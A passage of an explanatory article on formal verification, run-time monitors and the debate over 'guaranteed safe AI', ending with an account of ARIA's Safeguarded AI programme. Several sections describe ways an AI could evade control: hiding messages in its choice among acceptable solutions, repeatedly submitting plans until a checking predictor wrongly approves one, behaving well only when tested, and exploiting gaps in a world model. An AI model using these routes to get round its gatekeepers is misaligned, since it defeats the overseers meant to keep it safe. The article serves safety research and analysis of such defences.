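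The prediction monitor allows for errors that haven't appeared yet. If the real flow can exceed the chosen one by up to 0.1 liters per second, the monitor permits a flow of at most 0.15, so the tank can't overflow before the next measurement. But if the unexplained inflow is 0.3, the level reaches 100.4 before any monitor can react. Mitsch and Platzer accept that no guarantee is possible if there is no limit on how far reality can differ from the model.

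Monitoring still relies on the model's error staying below a known limit from one measurement to the next. This is a weaker assumption than the model being right for the whole run, and engineers can often justify it for a tank or a slow robot.

Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, extended the chain of proofs from the model to the program that runs on the machine, and tested the resulting controllers and monitors on commodity robots. This addresses some of the weak points that Fonseca and colleagues found, such as errors in the verification tools. Safety then depends on how well the physical model matches reality, which the monitors check during operation. For ACAS X, the second 2015 paper suggests checking each advisory against the safe regions in flight and replacing any that fail.

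### Early warning and a safe fallback

A monitor prevents an accident only if the model's error causes some harmless discrepancy first. In the water tank, an extra 0.2 liters is such a discrepancy, because it does no damage while the tank is far from full. The falling robot's model gives a fall a probability of 0.001 per step, so no single step contradicts it, and a monitor can detect the error only by counting falls, the accidents it is meant to prevent. If the true probability is 0.002, it typically takes about 12,000 steps for the evidence to favor 0.002 over 0.001 by 100 to 1, and by then the robot has fallen about 24 times.

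A world model in which the agent's off switch works and one in which it is broken may predict identical observations until somebody presses the switch. Operators would have to test it regularly, at times when a failure would do no harm. Even then, they would learn only whether it works under test conditions.

The monitor also has to react while escape is still possible. *A Method for Formal Verification of Neural Network Collision Avoidance Controller* has a useful classification of states. In a "safeable" state, the aircraft can take any action now and still avoid the intruder at the next step. In a "critical" state, it can do so only if it takes the right action now. In an "unsafe" state, no current action guarantees escape, and in a "fail" state a collision is unavoidable or has already happened. A fallback controller has to take over by the time the state is critical. But the classification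 comes from a model, so if the model is too optimistic, a state labeled safeable may already be unsafe.

The fallback needs its own safety proof, and that proof can't rest on the assumption that has just failed. Suppose a car traveling at 30 meters per second has an emergency stop that assumes braking at 7 meters per second squared, which would stop the car in 64 meters. On ice the car might brake at only 2 meters per second squared and need 225 meters. If a monitor detects the ice 100 meters before an obstacle and triggers the stop, the car crashes even though the model predicts it will stop in time. The designers would have to calculate the trigger distance for the worst surface the car may drive on, and the car would then have to go slower or leave larger gaps everywhere.

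Some systems have no safe way to stop. A tank controller can close the inlet, but an aircraft has to keep flying, and a walking robot that freezes mid-stride may fall over. ACAS X's table contains billions of grid points where no advisory passes the safety test, so a fallback limited to the same advisories could not guarantee safety there.

### Keeping several models

A system that switches to its fallback whenever its only model fails may be safe but useless in a changed environment. In 2019, Nathan Fulton and André Platzer proposed giving a learning agent several verified models instead. The agent discards any model that observations contradict and takes only actions that are safe under every remaining model.

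Suppose the water tank may have an unexplained inflow of 0, 0.1 or 0.2 liters per second. At 99.5 liters, the models for these inflows allow flows of up to 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05 respectively, so the controller starts with at most 0.05. If the next measurement shows an inflow of 0.1, the controller discards the other two models and can use the limit for 0.1 from then on. Caution therefore restricts the controller less as evidence accumulates, as with a shrinking uncertainty set.

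The guarantee assumes realizability, meaning that one of the three candidate models is correct. If the true inflow is 0.3, the first measurement contradicts all three. This check improves on comparing the candidates only with each other, as a Bayesian learner does, because it can reveal that they are all wrong. But if the tank was at 99.5 liters, it has already overflowed by the time of the measurement. At 90 liters, the controller would still have time to use its fallback.

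### Certifying part of a model

While a monitor checks the transitions an agent actually makes, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, identify transitions the agent already understands, so that designers could rely on its plans only where they use those transitions. They prove that an agent with an imperfect policy can't stay within any fixed failure rate on all goals if the goals can be arbitrarily long. Because this rules out a single guarantee for everything the agent might do, they certify individual transitions.

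The test estimates a probability from the agent's choices. Suppose a move succeeds with probability 0.73 and the agent will attempt it nine times. The tester offers a choice between two goals, exactly r successes or exactly r + 1, and the agent's first action shows which it prefers. A capable agent prefers r + 1 until r reaches 7, when it switches to r because seven successes are more likely than eight. The estimate is (r + 0.5)/(n + 1), where n is the number of attempts, which gives 0.75.

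If the agent's chance of success on these goals is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible, the error in the estimate of the true probability P is at most

1 / (2(n+1)(1−2δ)) + δP(1−P) / (1−2δ)

For a perfect agent and 99 attempts, the error bound is 0.005. An earlier bound, for agents that perform well on every goal, shrank as 1/√n, so the new bound allows much shorter tests for the same accuracy.

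The bound is still too loose for rare accidents. An error of 0.005 in the chance of a fall per step can change the risk over 50 steps by up to 22 percentage points. The falling robot's model could understate that chance by only 0.000025 per step before the 5% requirement failed. Certifying that level of accuracy would require goals with about 20,000 attempts, and the agent's failure rate would have to be below about 2.4% however long the goals were. Lu and colleagues also assume that the agent can always get from any state to any other, which excludes permanent damage.

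A more basic limitation is that the certification algorithm needs the true transition probability as an input. It checks whether the agent's choices are consistent with that probability, so the tester must already have measured it or have a trusted simulator. The algorithm is useful for an agent whose internal model nobody can read. In an explicit planner, engineers can look up the model's probability, but finding the true probability is the hard part.

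Even with good certificates, designers would have to keep the planner within the certified part of the model. If a robot's plan depends on a step succeeding, the designers need to certify that outcome, but they also need to know how often the step leads somewhere else and whether the model is accurate there.

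## The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Aircraft, water tanks and racing cars obey physics that engineers can write down. Some researchers want the same kind of conditional proof for AI systems at or above human ability, whose actions could affect almost anything. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named this family of proposals and gave it its usual form. Its seventeen authors include Joar Skalse, Alessandro Abate and Sanjit Seshia, whose own research deals with wrong or incomplete models. Critics doubt that these researchers can avoid such models.

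### A model, a specification and a verifier

The framework has three components. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification relative to the model. The guarantee can be a proof or an upper bound on the probability of a violation. The model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, overestimate the range of possible outcomes. An uncertainty set does this for transition probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues extend the idea to people, whom a model can represent as a set of possible behaviors without probabilities.

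In one version, a powerful AI proposes a plan and a proof that the plan meets the specification, and a "gatekeeper" checks the proof before anyone carries out the plan. Finding the proof may be very hard, but the checker needs only a few hundred lines of code, and the AI can remain a black box.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety they would provide. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1, causal models that human experts have fully audited are at level 3, and models proved to be sound simplifications of fundamental physics are at level 4. Level 5 has no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. Potential-based reward bonuses come close to level 5, since they preserve the ranking of policies under any transition function. A ban on physical harm can't reach it, because any action would hurt someone in some possible world.

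### The case for proofs

Dalrymple and colleagues' main argument for guaranteed safe AI is that testing is weak. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of release. An attacker can give a network a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without the trigger, and a deceptive system might recognize a test and behave well only during it. Testing also assumes that later conditions will resemble the tested ones, but powerful AI would itself help change those conditions.

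Proponents of guaranteed safe AI compare it to bridge engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. They conclude that developers should have to provide similar assurance for AI above some level of capability.

The paper overstates what testing shows in one place, and correcting this strengthens its case. It suggests that a million miles without intervention probably puts a self-driving car's failure rate below one per million miles. But a car with exactly that rate would have a 37% chance of completing the test without a failure, and at 95% confidence the test only rules out rates above about three per million miles.

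The bridge comparison is less convincing for a planner. Unlike a bridge, a planner searches through possible plans, and it may choose one because the model is wrong about it.

### Whether anyone can build the model

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the approach, argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used a formal tool to show that the Perseverance Mars rover's landing software would not fail because of its own bugs. This did not show that the landing itself would succeed, and according to one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the failure risk of Mars missions.

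Dickson thinks nobody will soon be able to build an adequate model for the most serious AI threats or measure the starting conditions it needs. In Dickson's view, predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating the roughly 36 trillion cells of a human body over several years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time.

The framework's defenders reply that a model has to be true but doesn't have to be complete. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees is right whether the temperature is 10 or 40. Nora Ammann, one of the seventeen authors, applies this to the virus. A program would check every protein that the virus encodes against every protein on the surface of human cells, instead of simulating a body. If no pair could let the virus into a cell, it can't infect anyone. Because the check overestimates danger,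 it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

This replaces an impossible simulation with a smaller but still very hard one. It also covers only infection, so it could pass a sequence that encodes a toxin, which can harm people without infecting them.

Steve Omohundro, another co-author, narrows the task further. A biosafety board would approve a list of DNA sequences, and the proof would show only that a synthesizer will not make anything else. The proof needs no model of the human body, but the board still has to judge whether the sequences are safe. This version proves much less, and Dickson's objection is much weaker against it.

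Conservative models severely restrict an agent when people are part of its environment. Suppose a self-driving car passes a pedestrian standing 1.5 meters from its path, and the model allows anything a person could physically do, including running into the road at 3 meters per second. The pedestrian could be in front of the car in half a second. If the car reacts instantly and brakes at 7 meters per second squared, the fastest speed at which it can always either stop or get past in time is 7 meters per second, or about 25 kilometers per hour. To let the car drive at 50 kilometers per hour, the designers have to assume that pedestrians seldom run out like this, and someone has to check that assumption. In 2016, Seshia raised the same concern about broad models of city traffic.

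Dalrymple and colleagues have two other answers to the claim that the world is too complex. One is that a model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe over n steps stays safe in reality with probability at least

(1−ε)ⁿ

With ε at one in 10,000 and n at 1,000, the bound is about 90%. But ε has to hold for the steps the AI chooses. If the model is wrong about only one action in 10,000, but the best-looking plan begins with that action, ε for that plan is 1 and the bound is zero.

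Their other answer is that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans, so if such an AI is possible, sufficiently accurate models must be possible too. This doesn't quite follow, because a dangerous AI needs only one plan that works and can correct its mistakes along the way, while a verifier needs a model that is right about every plan the AI might submit. The AI's model might also be unreadable to humans. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behavior can be both highly accurate and interpretable.

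### Whether the problem only moves

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who likes formal verification and maintains a software-testing library with about a million users, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that designers who have a world model, a specification and a verifier "haven't actually solved the problem". They still have to convince everyone that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather designers did threat modeling directly, by listing the dangers that concern them and asking why each would or wouldn't be a problem.

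Dalrymple and colleagues respond that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes these beliefs explicit. A list of threats also relies on such beliefs. They add that if no model is accurate enough to ensure that a specification is met, ensuring it is presumably impossible. This claim is too strong for ordinary failures, because repeated trials can bound their rate without a world model, but it is more persuasive for rare disasters.

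The record of verified systems supports both sides, because explicit assumptions can be audited but someone has to do the work. Jeannin and colleagues found questionable advice in ACAS X's table by comparing it with a second explicit model, and a discussion of threats would probably not have revealed it. But the developers of the verified servers that Fonseca and colleagues examined had missed false assumptions about networks and disks.

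Both sides also favor run-time monitors that can trigger a safe mode. In Dalrymple and colleagues' self-driving car example, the car would have a backup system with a smaller specification and weaker assumptions about its surroundings. Monitoring is useful even with a real guarantee, because the guarantee depends on assumptions and a monitor checks whether they hold. Hatfield-Dodds has remarked that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless, but the better criticism is that a monitor may react too late.

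### Where the two sides part

There is little dispute about sufficiently closed environments. Hatfield-Dodds wants formal methods in the portfolio of safety methods, and Dickson expects them to keep improving cars and drones. Ammann accepts that the framework suits fields with solid science and no dominant chaotic dynamics, such as electricity grids and supply chains. He also accepts that it is not promising for chatbots.

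Advocates and critics disagree about whether the tractable uses include the ones that matter most for AI risk. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the most capable AI to argue that it is necessary. The complaint has some merit, because Ammann intends the framework for systems that might be able to manipulate people, and nobody has shown how to write a conservative model of human psychology.

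Ammann's answer is to contain the AI, which would never talk to anyone and would only submit solutions to formal problems, such as a schedule for a power grid. It might still hide a message or a harmful side effect in its choice among acceptable schedules, so the gatekeeper could also demand a proof that the solution is unique. The AI could then only give that solution or decline, which would limit its influence to one bit. A choice among 1,000 acceptable schedules could carry about ten bits. Few practical problems have a single acceptable solution, so designers would often have to tolerate more influence or add requirements until only one solution remained.

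If the world model overestimates every danger, a more capable planner only finds better safe plans, but any gap in the model makes such a planner more likely to find a plan that depends on the gap, as the exploitation theorem would suggest. Ammann therefore sets an upper limit on the AI's ability and excludes systems that could discover and exploit new physical principles by reasoning alone. Such a system could know more about the environment than the people who wrote the model, and it might be hard to tell when an AI has exceeded the limit.

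Ammann wants AI assistants to draft formal models and look for counterexamples, and human experts to audit the result. Dickson expects AI to help much more with proofs than with models. Dickson also points out that a customer can't easily tell whether a proof describes the machine in front of them or a slightly different one. Defenders of guaranteed safe AI suggest cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

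### Guardrails in the planner and a predictor outside it

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, wants to build safety into planning. In a design he published in 2022 and has since promoted as "objective-driven AI", the agent uses a learned world model to search for actions that minimize a cost. The cost combines the task objective with guardrail objectives that training can't alter, such as a penalty for hurting people. The agent can't simply ignore a guardrail, because it can only choose actions by minimizing the total cost.

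LeCun's guardrails score predicted outcomes, so they can fail when the predictions are wrong. LeWorldModel, which produced the false grasps in Sommer and Schilling's experiments, uses the type of architecture that LeCun advocates. Those plans would have passed a guardrail against dropping the cube. The design requires neither a model that overestimates danger nor a verifier that checks the plan, so it can pursue safety objectives but doesn't bound the probability of violating them. The guardrails would also have to act as strict limits or outweigh every possible gain from the task.

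Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning and a co-author of the framework, wants to separate prediction from action. In 2025, he founded the nonprofit LawZero to develop "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. One intended use is to act as a guardrail for an ordinary agent.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe how such a predictor could learn to approximate Bayesian calculation, which is usually intractable to do exactly. A neural network would sample theories about the world and estimate their probabilities. More computing power should bring the estimates closer to the correct probabilities, and training could continue during operation. The designers could also favor theories that keep their meaning when translated into ordinary language and back, so that people can read them.

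Neural networks are often confidently wrong in new situations, and this approach addresses that failure. But even with more computing, it still depends on the initial set of theories, and Bengio's own harm bound requires that set to include the true theory.

An agent has a reason to look for mistakes in the predictor that checks its plans, even if the predictor has no goals. Suppose the predictor wrongly approves one dangerous plan in 10,000. An agent that submits 10,000 such plans, each with an independent chance of approval, has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. The predictor's error rate on ordinary plans would therefore be a poor measure of its safety against a persistent agent. Operators could limit the number of attempts, or shut the agent down after a few rejections.

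### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest practical test of these ideas was supposed to be Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, the framework's first author. The plan was to build mathematical tools, train an AI to use them, and show in real industries that a gatekeeper could make advanced AI safe and useful. In April 2025, the University of Oxford announced two of the nine application teams (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025).

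The plan has since changed twice. First, ARIA cancelled the £18 million machine-learning strand shortly before applications closed and put the money into the mathematical tools instead. In ARIA's November 2025 interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, and that many of the abilities the strand was meant to develop now seemed likely to arrive without it.

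ARIA then dropped its planned second round of funding for physical applications but allowed existing projects to run to their scheduled end. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the original aim was to demonstrate a safer way of deploying AI than an open chat interface. That aim assumed that developers might not make high-risk models openly available, an assumption ARIA considers disproved.

In the revised programme thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Ammann had by then succeeded Dalrymple, who became technical advisor. Hatfield-Dodds had argued that restricting AI to verified tools would be uncompetitive and unstable, since anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and doing what it says. The setback for gatekeepers resembles that objection more than it resembles any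 failure of the mathematics.

The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity and on tools that let many AI agents produce verified software. By October 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. It also had an open call for teams to build security-critical components whose main properties have machine-checked proofs under stated assumptions. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team and a deadline of 31 October.

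This work has a precedent in HACMS, an earlier US military research programme that produced verified components that withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with a crew. Software is also a much more closed environment than a street or a human body. ARIA attributes the change to urgency and the pace of AI, not to any difficulty in modeling the physical world, but the change postpones the test that the critics most wanted.

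The programme has so far delivered mainly groundwork. The theory teams intend to jointly produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and proofs. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists some of these projects as closed by September 2026, including Vanessa Kosoy's on learning theory, and others as still active, including Abate's on certifying AI agents. A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains had interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of the processes and identified promising uses. It was working with industrial partners, but ARIA's account does not report a planner running a real supply chain under a proved guarantee.

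The programme is due to end in late 2027, and several of the disputed questions are on Ammann's own list of open problems. As AI agents do more of the proving, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit. Questions in the thesis include how an outsider can know that a proof belongs to the system in use, which Dickson also asked, and how much the tools can rely on AI systems that may not be aligned.

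The cybersecurity projects should produce more direct evidence. According to ARIA's call for proposals, teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group will attack each verified system. If ARIA publishes the successful attacks and the assumption each one broke, researchers will have a larger version of Fonseca and colleagues' study, but with attackers looking for the gaps.
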